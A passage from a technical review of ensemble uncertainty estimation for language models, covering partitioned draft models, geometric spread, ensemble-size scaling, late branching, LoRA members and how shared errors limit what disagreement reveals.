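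Different noise levels also complicate the comparison with GKD and MiniLLM, two published methods for training small models to imitate large ones. Park and colleagues started both from weights with noise of strength 0.1. GKD had an RMSE of 0.311 and MiniLLM 0.303, compared with 0.204 for the partitioned drafts. Both methods also train on answers that the draft itself writes. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in RMSE comes from the training method and how much from the noise.

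Another explanation, from Park and colleagues, is that without separate data the drafts all collapse onto the target's average prediction and stop disagreeing. Both terms of the estimate would then be close to zero, so the RMSE would depend only on the reference values and be the same for drafts of any size. With the 8B target and shared data, the RMSE was 0.317 for the 3B drafts and 0.593 for the 1B drafts. If the reference was the same in both cases, at least one group had not collapsed. It seems more likely that the 1B drafts were too far from the target. The average signed error would show which explanation is right, because scores would be too low if the drafts had collapsed and too high if they were too far from the target.

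### What the reference value measures

The noisy copies that form the reference all come from one trained model, so their disagreement reflects random noise and contains no data variance. Partitioned drafts vary with their training data, so there is no particular reason why adding partitions should bring their disagreement closer to the reference.

The reference value also depends on the strength of the noise. For weak noise, changes in the predictions are proportional to the noise, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence grows with the square of those changes. Doubling the noise should therefore roughly quadruple the reference value, which would change the RMSE even if the drafts and the target's knowledge stayed the same. A ranking of layouts by RMSE is more convincing if it holds at several noise levels.

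### Two descriptions of the 2 × 3 ensemble

The main text and the appendix describe the 2 × 3 ensemble differently. In the main text, six drafts form three pairs, and each pair is trained to imitate one noisy copy of the target. In the appendix, the six drafts come from two partitions with three drafts each. The appendix specifically explains the partition experiment, so its definition probably applies to the results above.

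The difference matters because averaging each pair of drafts before computing the score removes the disagreement within pairs, as in Kirsch's groups of networks. The overall average stays the same distance from the target, so the total score is lower. If the original score was too high, this would reduce the RMSE without changing the drafts or their data.

The paper also describes the training data inconsistently. In one passage, every draft has its own disjoint partition, while in another, three drafts share each partition. In a third, each dataset contains four sampled answers per GSM8K question, so every dataset could include the same questions with different answers. The drafts' predictions would then vary with the wording and mistakes of the sampled solutions, but not with the choice of problems. This data variance would probably be small, which would fit the tiny differences between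 one and three partitions.

### Ranking tokens and finding wrong answers

The changes in RMSE had little effect on how well the scores ranked the uncertainty. Spearman correlations with the reference were:

| Drafts | 8B target, 3B drafts | 8B target, 1B drafts | 3B target, 1B drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.878 | 0.819 | 0.833 |
| Shared data, noisy start | 0.916 | 0.884 | 0.888 |
| Separate data, noisy start | 0.918 | 0.890 | 0.890 |
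| Separate data, no added noise | 0.917 | 0.895 | 0.902 |

Training the drafts improved the ranking, but how the researchers divided the data barely mattered. The paper reports that its recommended method has the highest correlation in every case, but with 3B drafts the noisy version's correlation is 0.001 higher. The 1B drafts with shared data and noisy starts had a worse RMSE than without training but a clearly better ranking. These drafts apparently put the tokens in roughly the right order but on the wrong scale. Fitting a scale factor on separate data before calculating the RMSE would show how much of the difference between methods remains.

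The practical test was whether the scores could identify wrong answers to GSM8K problems. Untrained 3B drafts had an AUROC of 0.7853, trained partitioned drafts 0.7839, and the baseline, which adds noise to the 8B target, 0.7823. These differences are at most a fifth of the standard deviation in a similar test with the same 8B model, where Zhang and colleagues measured 0.783 for epistemic uncertainty, with a standard deviation of 0.016 over three random seeds. Six partitioned 1B drafts had an AUROC of 0.7781, although their RMSE was more than twice that of the 3B drafts. Closeness to the noisy reference therefore indicates little about how well a score finds errors.

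The untrained drafts may have done so well partly because Meta had already trained them to imitate larger Llama models. According to NVIDIA's *Model Information* page for Llama 3.2, Meta used the outputs of the 8B and 70B Llama 3.1 models as token-level targets when pretraining the 1B and 3B models. The "untrained" drafts lacked only the extra training on GSM8K answers.

Answer length may also raise every method's AUROC. Zhang and colleagues tested a score that treats longer answers as less reliable. On GSM8K answers from a 1B model, that score had an AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.718 for epistemic uncertainty summed over all tokens. If Park and colleagues also summed their token scores, part of their AUROC comes from length, whichever drafts they use.

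Training a draft can matter much more on other tasks. In *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, Grotov and Malykh (2026) used one 4B draft model to score the output of a 480B coding agent. A simple classifier used the draft's token probabilities to predict whether the agent's next action would run without an error. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the AUROC was 0.61 with an untrained draft and 0.77 after the draft had learned to imitate the agent. Training slightly worsened calibration error on held-out data, from 0.015 to 0.024, whereas Park and colleagues found that training improved calibration but not AUROC. Grotov and Malykh used no ensemble and report single runs, but the 0.16 gain in AUROC is hard to attribute to chance. One possible explanation is that the coding draft started much further from its target than the Llama drafts did.

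### Runs that would separate partitions from repeats

The nine drafts that Park and colleagues trained for each pair of models would already allow a better comparison. Taking one draft from each partition gives a 3 × 1 ensemble, the same size as a 1 × 3 ensemble. There are 27 ways to choose the 3 × 1 ensemble and three ways to choose the 1 × 3. Taking two drafts from each partition gives a 3 × 2 ensemble, which can be compared with a 2 × 3 ensemble because both have six drafts. These comparisons need no further training, but the ensembles would share many drafts, so 27 combinations would provide much less evidence than 27 independent ones.

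A larger experiment could train nine drafts on each of nine partitions. The 81 drafts would provide every layout in this table, with the pool size in each cell:

| | 1 draft per partition | 3 drafts per partition | 9 drafts per partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 partition | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 partitions | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 9 partitions | 9 | 27 | 81 |

Moving along a row adds repeats on the same data. Moving down a column adds partitions and members together, as Park and colleagues did. Cells with the same pool size show the effect of exchanging repeats for partitions, and with nine drafts there are three of them: 1 × 9, 3 × 3 and 9 × 1. The experiment could run as follows:

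1. Divide the questions at random into nine equal groups, and keep all answers to a question in the same group. GSM8K has about 7,500 training questions, so each draft would train on about 830 questions with four answers each.
2. Train nine drafts per group with different seeds, the same number of training steps and no added noise. All of them start from the same pretrained weights, so the results describe variation in fine-tuning only.
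3. For every layout, report the divergence between drafts, the distance of their average from the target and the signed error, as well as the RMSE.
4. Repeat everything with several new random divisions of the questions, and report how much the results vary between divisions.
5. Train nine more drafts on all the questions, again without added noise. They would supply the combination of shared data and no noise that is missing from the published comparison. Comparing them with the 9 × 1 ensemble would also show what partitioning costs a team with a fixed dataset.
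6. Repeat the 1 × 9 and 9 × 1 layouts with starting noise of 0.1 and 0.5, to measure how much the noise itself changes the RMSE.
7. Recalculate the reference value with weaker and stronger noise, and check whether the order of the layouts stays the same.

The divergence between drafts is the most useful result for comparing layouts. If it is clearly higher for 9 × 1 than for 1 × 9, the choice of training questions affects the drafts' predictions, and if it is about the same, the choice has little effect. The two-term sum should have the same average in every cell, so the layouts should differ mainly in how much that sum varies across rebuilds of the ensemble.

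Because each draft uses only a ninth of the questions, training all 81 takes about as much computation as training nine drafts on the full dataset.

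## What added members contribute in language-model ensembles

Park and colleagues increased the number of members and the amount of data together. Other researchers have added members to language-model ensembles while keeping the data fixed. In most of these ensembles, the members all train on the same text and differ only in their seeds, which makes the ensembles 1 × K configurations. Their disagreement includes training-run variance but no data variance, so the results can't show what separate partitions would add.

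Adding a member to an ensemble can lower the loss of the combined prediction, raise the disagreement score, or make that score better at predicting where the models are wrong. These effects don't always occur together, and many of the experiments measured only the loss. For a language model, loss is the average of −ln p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

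### The second, third and tenth members

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for the lowest loss achievable with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited computation. They trained models with 300 million parameters for 16 passes each through the text. They then combined the models into an ensemble by averaging their logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

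A single 300-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.57 nats per token. Adding members lowered the ensemble's loss toward an estimated limit of 3.34, and the excess over that limit fell roughly as 1/K, where K is the number of members. Larger single models also had a lower loss, but their estimated limit was 3.43, and an ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models already had a lower loss than that.

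If the 1/K rule held exactly, the K-th member would remove 1/(K(K − 1)) of the initial excess of 0.23. That is a half for the second member, a sixth for the third and a ninetieth for the tenth:

| Members | Predicted loss | Reduction from the last member added | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.570 | – | 0% |
| 2 | 3.455 | 0.115 | 50% |
| 3 | 3.417 | 0.038 | 67% |
| 5 | 3.386 | 0.012 | 80% |
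| 10 | 3.363 | 0.003 | 90% |

The tenth member's contribution is smaller than the variation in loss between individual models trained with different seeds, which had a standard deviation of 0.008.

The best training settings for an ensemble differed from those for a single model. Doubling the number of passes over the data and halving the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the ensemble's estimated loss limit from 3.34 to 3.27. An ensemble of eight members trained this way had a loss of 3.32. By the 1/K rule, one such member alone would have a loss of about 3.67, worse than the best single model. Kim and colleagues suggest that members which overfit more may learn different aspects of the data. They also estimate that even an unlimited number of 150-million-parameter members would not bring the loss down to 3.43, while letting both the size and the number of members grow lowers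 the limit to 3.17.

In an appendix, the researchers tested which random choice produces the benefit by training five models with different initial weights, five with the data in different orders, and five with both. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076, 0.0072 and 0.0082 respectively, but five models are too few to tell these values apart. The losses of the resulting ensembles show more clearly that varying either choice alone gave most of the benefit, and that data order helped more than initial weights. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement rose by only about 4% on average when they varied the data order as well as the initial weights. Both studies reordered the same text, so the effect of data order is part of training-run variance.

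The members also have to train independently. In an early test, Kim and colleagues trained ten models jointly, updating all of them through their combined prediction, and the loss was only 0.02 lower than a single model's.

None of these experiments measured uncertainty, and a single model can keep most of an ensemble's improvement in loss. Kim and colleagues had the eight-member ensemble generate text, then trained one 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original data. This model reached a loss of 3.36, keeping 83% of the ensemble's improvement. However, it can't provide a disagreement score on its own because there are no other members to compare it with.

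### Geometric spread

The disagreement score that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mostly use, geometric spread, has an exact connection to loss. It starts from the geometric pool, which averages the logarithms of the members' probabilities and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1. Averaging logits gives the same prediction. For answer y,

q(y) = (1/Z) × exp[(1/K) × Σ ln p_k(y)]

where Z is the sum of the exponential term over all possible answers. Geometric spread is −ln Z. It is zero if all members agree and positive otherwise.

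Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−ln q(y) = average of [−ln p_k(y)] − spread

The left side is the pool's loss if y is correct, and the first term on the right is the members' average loss. Pooling therefore gives a loss lower than that average by exactly the spread, whichever answer is correct. The spread can be calculated without knowing the correct answer.

The three members from the beginning of this reference gave an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 of being correct. Their geometric pool gives that answer a probability of 0.642. The spread is 0.164 nats, compared with a Jensen-Shannon score of 0.137 nats.

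| | Members' average loss | Pool's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is correct | 0.607 | 0.443 | 0.164 |
| The answer is wrong | 1.192 | 1.028 | 0.164 |

The same identity sets a minimum for the members' error. If p is the true distribution of the next token, averaging over p gives

average of KL(p ‖ p_k) = KL(p ‖ q) + spread

The members' average distance from the truth is at least as large as their spread, because a Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative. High disagreement on an input therefore proves that the members are wrong about its probabilities, even if their pool is right. They can also be wrong when they agree, because the pool's own divergence from the truth, KL(p ‖ q), can be any size. This holds however the members got their data, including from disjoint partitions.

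For predictions that are close together, the expected spread follows the usual finite-size factor, (K − 1)/K. If an unlimited ensemble has a spread of ρ, then K members recover ρ × (1 − 1/K) on average, and the pool's loss is

members' average loss − ρ + ρ/K

This is the 1/K rule that Kim and colleagues observed. They also averaged logits, so their 0.23 is an estimate of ρ. Under this rule, going from five members to ten raises the uncorrected spread by a tenth of ρ and lowers the loss by the same amount, while the corrected score stays the same on average.

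### Disagreement in larger models

A model's loss has an irreducible part, due to chance in the text itself, and a reducible part. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that the reducible part is the epistemic uncertainty of a calibrated model. When they checked calibration on 45 public models, adjusting the whole predicted distribution lowered the held-out loss by less than 0.34%, though such a test can miss other calibration errors. The spread among ensemble members' predictions shows part of the epistemic uncertainty, but not the reducible loss that remains after pooling.

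Disagreement between ensemble members does not reveal the errors they share, including those caused by the limits of the model family and by anything all members failed to learn from their shared data. Data variance contributes to these hidden errors in a seed ensemble because its members train on the same data. Training the members on separate partitions could reveal some of this variance, but each member would then have less data and probably a higher loss.

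The researchers studied how both parts change with model size by comparing public models that exist in several versions and their own small models that predict text one byte at a time. Spread fell with the number of parameters N as N^(−γ), with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20, so a model ten times larger has about 17% to 37% less spread. The invisible part fell faster, by an estimated 32% to 53% for each tenfold increase in parameters.

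The table shows the smallest and largest sizes in the main seed comparisons for two public families, Pythia and Delphi. The spread is corrected for the number of members, which was three for Delphi and six or eight for Pythia.

| Models | Parameters | Spread (nats per byte) | Visible share of reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million | 0.0471 | 8.1% |
| Pythia | 405 million | 0.0297 | 11.7% |
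| Delphi | 447 million | 0.0309 | 9.3% |
| Delphi | 9.7 billion | 0.0162 | 14.4% |

Even an unlimited number of seeds would leave more than 85% of these models' reducible loss invisible to disagreement. The shares depend on the irreducible loss, which is unknown. The table assumes 0.334 nats per byte, the lowest loss any model in the study achieved on the test text. At 0.260, the lower end of the researchers' range, the visible share for the largest Delphi model would be about 9% instead of 14.4%. The share would still grow with model size, but if the irreducible loss were zero, it would shrink with size for all the public families. Extrapolating to a trillion parameters gives visible shares of 13% to 33%, depending on the family.

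Spread depended less on other factors. In the byte-level models, it changed little once training had passed 25 bytes of text per parameter. In three pairs of Qwen models, context beyond 16 tokens had only a small effect. The subject of the text mattered more, with higher spread for chess games, folk tunes, chemical formulas and formal proofs than for web text. Disagreement declined more slowly with model size on difficult tokens, so these tokens made up a larger share of the total as models grew.

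A threshold chosen for small models will therefore flag fewer inputs when a team switches to larger ones. Part of the drop is justified because the larger models have less reducible loss. But the spread shrinks more slowly than the loss it is supposed to indicate, so the same score corresponds to a smaller total error in a larger model.

### More members or one larger model

Well before these experiments, researchers disagreed about whether an ensemble is better than one larger model. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) studied image classifiers in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* and argued that a larger network can provide the same benefits. In one test, an ensemble of four networks and a single wider network had practically the same Brier score, which measures the squared error of predicted probabilities.

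Ensembling and the wider network also helped on mostly the same images. Their per-image improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary test images and 0.76 on a newly collected test set. Part of that correlation arises because both improvements are measured against the same small network. But the similarity was about what the researchers would expect between two equally good ensembles, and they found no reason to prefer an ensemble over a well-chosen single model.

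Kim and colleagues' results favour ensembles over larger single models, at least when data is scarce. From a starting loss of 3.57, an ensemble of unlimited 300-million-parameter models would reduce the loss by 0.23, while a single model of unlimited size would reduce it by only 0.14. An ensemble of two 300-million-parameter models also did better than one 600-million-parameter model.

With more data, a larger model has more to gain. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compare K members of N parameters each with one model of K × N parameters trained on the same data, which takes about the same computation. They assume that the part of the loss due to limited model size is a × N^(−α), and that an unlimited ensemble has a spread of c × N^(−γ). Compared with one member, the larger model lowers the loss by

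a × (1 − K^(−α)) × N^(−α)

and the ensemble lowers it by

c × (1 − 1/K) × N^(−γ)

Since α is larger than γ, the larger model's gain shrinks faster as N grows. The ensemble has the lower loss once its members have more parameters than

N* = [a(1 − K^(−α)) / (c(1 − 1/K))]^(1/(α − γ))

In practice, a team with more computation would also train a larger single model on more data. If the single model and the ensemble members all use the best balance of parameters and data for their computation, the single model has √K times the parameters and √K times the data of each member. The numerator in the brackets then becomes 2a(1 − K^(−α/2)), and the crossover occurs at a larger size.

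The formula's predictions are very imprecise because α and γ are close. If they differ by 0.1, the exponent is 10, so a 20% error in the bracketed term changes N* by a factor of six. For a pair of Pythia models trained on the same data as the single model, the predicted crossover lies between 2.9 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per member. For pairs from DataDecide, another public model family, it lies between 20 billion and 750 billion at equal training compute. These ranges reflect only the uncertainty about the irreducible loss.

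A third member becomes worthwhile only at even larger model sizes, because it adds only a sixth of the possible spread. For three DataDecide models to outperform two larger ones, each of the three would need between 1.3 trillion and 620 trillion parameters.

Most of the ensembles that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured still had a higher loss than the larger model, although the gap generally narrowed with size. One pair of DataDecide models with 371 million parameters each shows how much depends on the comparison:

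| Single model | Training tokens | Loss (nats per byte) | Pair's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 759 million parameters | 29.5 billion | 0.5650 | 0.0056 |
| 598 million parameters | 36.7 billion | 0.5594 | 0.00002 |

The pair's loss was 0.5594. It clearly beat the single model trained on the same amount of data, but only tied with the smaller single model, which was trained on more data with about the same computation. All were intermediate or final checkpoints from existing training runs, which nobody had optimized for this comparison. On the specialized texts, where members disagree more, many ensembles beat the single model.

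These are all comparisons of loss. A team that wants a disagreement score needs at least two ensemble members anyway, so the higher loss is one of the drawbacks it has to accept to get the score.

### Whether disagreement shows where models are wrong

Abe and colleagues also doubted that disagreement adds anything to the members' own uncertainty. Their ensembles of five image classifiers disagreed more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. But among images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, the variance between members was nearly the same for familiar and unfamiliar images. The increase in disagreement was therefore predictable from the members' own uncertainty.

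Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested the scores differently on language models. Since the true distribution of the next token is unknown, they used a stronger model as a reference and measured how far the members' predictions were from its predictions in each context. They then used either the ensemble's spread or one member's entropy to predict that distance. For the largest models tested in each family, the table gives R², the share of the distance's variation across contexts that each score explained, where 1 is perfect.

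| Models | Members | Parameters per member | Reference model | R² of spread | R² of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 3 | 410 million | MPT-30B | 0.351 | 0.265 |
| DataDecide | 3 | 598 million | OLMo-7B | 0.273 | 0.127 |
| Delphi | 3 | 9.7 billion | Delphi 25B | 0.347 | 0.116 |
| Qwen | 2 | 14 billion | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.536 | 0.096 |

Spread was the better predictor in all four families at these sizes. For the small byte-level models, entropy was better at every size.

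Part of this success follows from the test's design, because the spread is one component of the quantity it is meant to predict. When the reference replaces the truth in the identity above, the members' average distance from the reference equals their uncorrected spread plus the pool's distance from the reference. The Qwen result may also be too favourable. Its two members are models from different generations, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, rather than runs that differ only in seed, and the reference belongs to one of those generations. Wherever the generations differ, both the spread and the Qwen3 member's distance from the reference are likely to rise.

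The two studies' findings are closer than their conclusions. Abe and colleagues found that ensembling helps on the inputs where a larger network would also help, and concluded that disagreement provides no information that a larger network could not. But the test on language models measured where a larger model would do better, which may be useful to a team that cannot use one. The studies also differ on whether disagreement adds information beyond a single model's own uncertainty. Abe and colleagues held the members' uncertainty constant, whereas Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared spread and entropy separately and did not report how much spread adds once entropy is known.

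The R² test used only two or three members, so it doesn't show how reliability changes with ensemble size. Noise in such small ensembles probably lowered the R² of spread, and more members might raise it. Multiplying the scores by K/(K − 1) would not raise it, because the prediction already includes a fitted scale factor.

### Members that share part of their training

Training several language models from scratch takes a lot of compute, so many ensembles share most of their training history. One method, late branching, trains one model partway, copies it, and trains each copy on the remaining data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested it with pairs of byte-level models. The table shows how much the pairs retained of the spread between fully independent models in the five larger sizes, from 2.7 million to 170 million parameters.

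| Shared part of training | Spread retained |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90–95% |
| 2.5% | 83–89% |
| 12.5% | 66–70% |
| 62.5% | 25–38% |

On recent web text, two models that shared a fraction f of their training lost about 0.857 × f^0.445 of the spread between independently trained models. Branching halfway through training loses about 63% of the spread but saves only a quarter of the computation for a pair. Each size had only one original model and one independent model for comparison, so the exact numbers could change with other seeds. The formula also fails at f = 1, where it gives a loss of 85.7% even though identical models have no spread.

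Models can disagree less without being more accurate. At 2.7 million parameters, the average member loss was 1.542 bits per byte both for a pair trained independently and for a pair that shared 62.5% of training. Pooling predictions reduced the loss by 0.030 bits per byte for the independent pair but by only 0.007 for the pair that shared training. The models that shared training made more similar errors, so their disagreement showed less of the uncertainty.

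Another experiment rewarded one branch during training for disagreeing with the other. Across four sizes, the strongest reward multiplied the spread by 2.3 to 2.7, but it also raised the members' average loss by 93% to 106% of the added spread. The geometric pool's loss hardly changed, and ordinary averaging of probabilities gave a slightly worse result than without the reward. The larger spread mostly reflected errors that the reward had caused. In the retuning by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, the members were weaker but the ensemble as a whole had a lower loss.

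LoRA can produce ensemble members with less compute. It freezes a trained model and adds the product of two small trainable matrices to some of its weight matrices. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained pairs of these adapters on models that had completed 62.5% of training. The spread between paired adapters was a quarter to a half of that between full branches from the same checkpoint, or 9% to 18% of that between independent models. The rank of the added matrices, which limits how much they can change the model, had no consistent effect on spread. At the highest rank, the spread was still less than half of that between full branches.

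A pool of two adapters also always had a higher loss than a single full continuation, by 0.010 to 0.044 bits per byte. The adapters used different optimizer settings from the full continuations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training fewer weights. Both were trained further on general text, and fine-tuning on a new task could create other differences between members.

The results are still a reason to be cautious about low disagreement in a LoRA ensemble, which may mainly reflect the pretrained model its members share. The drafts in Park and colleagues' experiment also consisted of small add-on matrices on shared pretrained weights, which could be one reason their layout made so little difference.

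### Adding fine-tuned members

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues continued training a pretrained Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. All members trained on the same text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three mathematics tests:

| Members | GSM8K | MATH | MathQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.1 | 19.7 | 42.6 | 35.5 |
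| 2 | 49.3 | 21.8 | 45.1 | 38.7 |
| 4 | 51.8 | 23.0 | 46.1 | 40.3 |
| 8 | 53.0 | 23.5 | 45.3 | 40.6 |

The second member raised the mean of the three scores by 3.3 points, the next two together added 1.6, and the last four added 0.3. (The paper's own average for one model is 0.4 points higher than the mean used here.) If the gain in accuracy were proportional to 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of members, the first gain would imply a total of 4.9 points for four members and 5.8 for eight. The measured totals were 4.8 and 5.1. Four members also did better than a single model trained on 73 billion tokens with standard settings, which scored 39.2.

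These members probably stayed close together. Averaging their weights into one model worked slightly better than ensembling them, whereas averaging the weights of models trained from scratch gave nearly random answers. The experiment measured accuracy, not the quality of any uncertainty score.

Tests of ensembles that need less compute also find diminishing returns, though they differ in what they measure. *POETS* (2026) attaches several output heads to a shared language model and uses the differences between them to decide which outputs to explore. Performance improved with up to about eight heads, then leveled off. The method uses 16 by default because the heads share most of their computation and training takes only 7.7% longer. This test measures how well the heads help find good outputs, so it is only indirect evidence that their disagreement estimates uncertainty accurately.

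Calibration can keep improving after accuracy has levelled off. *ST-LoRA* (2026) applies LoRA to models that outline crops in photographs, rather than to language models. It saves a copy of the adapter every 20 passes through the data and uses the copies as ensemble members. Beyond five members, accuracy hardly changed, while calibration improved steadily. However, getting more members required longer training, up to 200 passes, which may explain some of the improvement.

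Memory is no longer a strong reason to keep such ensembles small. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues, 2026) splits each weight matrix into a set of directions and their strengths. All members share the directions, and each learns its own strengths. For a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, 16 members add only about 0.2% to the number of parameters, not counting their separate output layers. The method improved calibration with little change in accuracy and performed comparably to an ensemble of separate models. But the members share even more structure than LoRA adapters do, and good calibration of their averaged prediction does not show that their disagreement captures what independent training runs would reveal.

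*Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* tested the uncertainty score directly on medical question answering, and four models did about as well as ten. The researchers ranked answers by uncertainty, set aside the most uncertain ones for an expert, and checked how well the models did on the rest. The result depends on the order of the scores, not their size.

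## Errors that all members share

A disagreement score can't detect mistakes that every member makes, and language models often make such mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

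Agreement is strong evidence only if the members fail independently. Suppose five models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five are right on 33% of the questions and all five are wrong on 0.03%, so a unanimous answer is correct 99.9% of the time. Now suppose a shared misconception makes all five wrong on 10% of the questions, and they fail independently on the rest. Each model is still right 80% of the time, but a unanimous answer is correct only 83% of the time. With twenty such models, the figure falls to 46%, because all twenty rarely agree on the questions the misconception doesn't affect, and more than half of their unanimous answers therefore come from the misconception.

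### The effective number of members

When members predict a quantity, the correlation between their errors determines how much averaging helps. Suppose each member's error averages zero over a set of questions and has variance σ², and let ρ now be the correlation between any two members' errors. The variance of the average of K errors contains K variances and K(K − 1) covariances:

(1/K²) × [Kσ² + K(K − 1)ρσ²] = σ² × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]/K

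The average of K_eff independent members would have a variance of σ²/K_eff. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of members:

K_eff = K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ)

The effective number of members equals K when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1. For any positive ρ, it approaches 1/ρ as K grows. If the correlation differs from pair to pair, ρ is the average over pairs. Survey statisticians use the same formula when people in one household or village tend to give similar answers.

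A higher error correlation ρ makes the ensemble average less accurate and reduces the disagreement between members. We can write each member's error as c + u, where c is common to all members and u is specific to one. The common part has variance ρσ² and cancels when we compare members, so the expected corrected variance between them is (1 − ρ)σ².

| Correlation ρ | K_eff for 5 members | For 10 | For 30 | Ceiling (1/ρ) | Expected disagreement as a share of σ² |
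|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 70% |
| 0.591 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.65 | 1.69 | 41% |
| 0.906 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 9% |

No calculation on the members' outputs alone can recover the common error. Three models that estimate 40, 50 and 60 disagree by the same amount whether the true value is 50 or 500. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this for ensembles of models that grade answers. Adding any amount to an answer's assumed true quality and subtracting it from every grader's error leaves all the grades unchanged. Finding the common error requires outside information, such as correct answers, or further assumptions.

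### Thirty estimates worth less than two

The last two correlations in the table come from Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the visitors to a conference drank. For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers to 529 such questions from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1.

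The errors of two answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591. Thirty answers from different models would therefore be worth

30/(1 + 29 × 0.591) = 30/18.1 = 1.65

independent answers, and an unlimited number would be worth only 1.69. For answers from the same model, the correlation was 0.906, so thirty were worth 1.10. When the researchers averaged thirty answers from one model, the typical error fell by a median of only 1.7%. It would have fallen by 74% to 79% if the answers had been independent and right on average for each question.

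These correlations describe how errors vary from question to question. For a given question, the answers of one model scattered almost independently around that model's average, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03, but they shared the distance between that average and the truth. In the two-level model of earlier sections, this is the distance between μ and the true answer, which no S × M configuration reveals. Members trained on disjoint partitions can be independent draws for every question and still have highly correlated errors across a test.

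All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this tendency explained a median of only 17% of the variance in a model's average error across questions. Mistakes in the answer key would also look like shared errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having such mistakes, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%. The correlation between different models was 0.557 on questions from the Science Olympiad and 0.368 on a small set about counting objects in containers, so thirty answers are equivalent to 1.7 and 2.6 independent answers, respectively. The study included no frontier models, and the models could not use their extended reasoning modes, so these figures may differ for stronger systems.

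The experiments also changed how much the models disagreed, with almost no effect on accuracy. When models in teams of five saw one another's answers and revised their own twice, the spread within a team fell by 93%, while the variance of the shared error changed by less than 1%. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, from 0.4 to 1.0 more than quadrupled the spread in four models but changed their teams' error by about 0.005 orders of magnitude. A disagreement threshold chosen before either change would be unsuitable after it.

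### An error floor for unlimited ensembles

Averaging numbers is a special case, and one might hope that a cleverer rule could combine yes-or-no answers without any remaining error. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that even the best possible rule leaves some error when all models are positively correlated. Their theorem assumes the following:

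- Each question has two possible answers, and each answer is correct equally often.
- Every model is right with the same probability α, which is above one half.
- Errors follow a Gaussian copula. For each question, model j has a hidden score Z_j = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ_j, and it errs when this score falls below a threshold. U is a normally distributed value common to all models, and ξ_j is the model's own normally distributed noise.
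- The hidden scores of every pair of models have the same positive correlation ρ.

As the number of models grows, the error rate under the best rule approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. U represents how easy the question is for all the models. With unlimited models, their own noise averages out and the share of wrong votes depends only on U. The best rule is then a majority vote, which fails whenever √ρ × U is below the threshold Φ⁻¹(1 − α). The formula is the probability of that event.

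For models that are right 80% of the time, the floor is 3.0% with a correlation of 0.2 and 12.8% with a correlation of 0.55. Turkmen and colleagues estimated an average correlation of 0.55 for twelve language models on medical questions. That correlation is between hidden scores rather than the errors themselves, so it can't replace ρ in the formula for K_eff.

In their experiments, the error stopped falling as they added models, but the theorem is only part of the reason. To apply the best rule, they had to estimate how likely each answer was to be correct for every pattern of votes. Twelve models can produce 4,096 patterns, and they had about 6,700 questions to estimate these probabilities from, so many patterns were rare or missing.

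The theorem limits the accuracy of the combined answer, but not how well disagreement identifies wrong answers. In the example with 80% accuracy, a correlation of 0.55 and unlimited models, under the theorem's assumptions, the majority is wrong 37% of the time when the vote splits 60 to 40, 7% of the time when it splits 90 to 10, and 0.8% of the time when it splits 99 to 1. The vote share would be a very good guide to errors even though 12.8% of the answers remain wrong. Conversely, an ensemble could be wrong on only 1% of questions and still have a useless disagreement score, if all its members give the same wrong answers.

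The copula is based on the assumption that near-unanimous mistakes are rare, and how much can be inferred from the vote share depends on that assumption. On the medical questions, the number of models that failed together was close to what the copula predicted. A shared misconception like the one in the first example would violate the assumption.

### Comparing models from different developers

In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues tested whether comparing models from different developers improves an uncertainty score based on one model's repeated answers. They used five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) on ten tasks, including trivia, translation and summaries.

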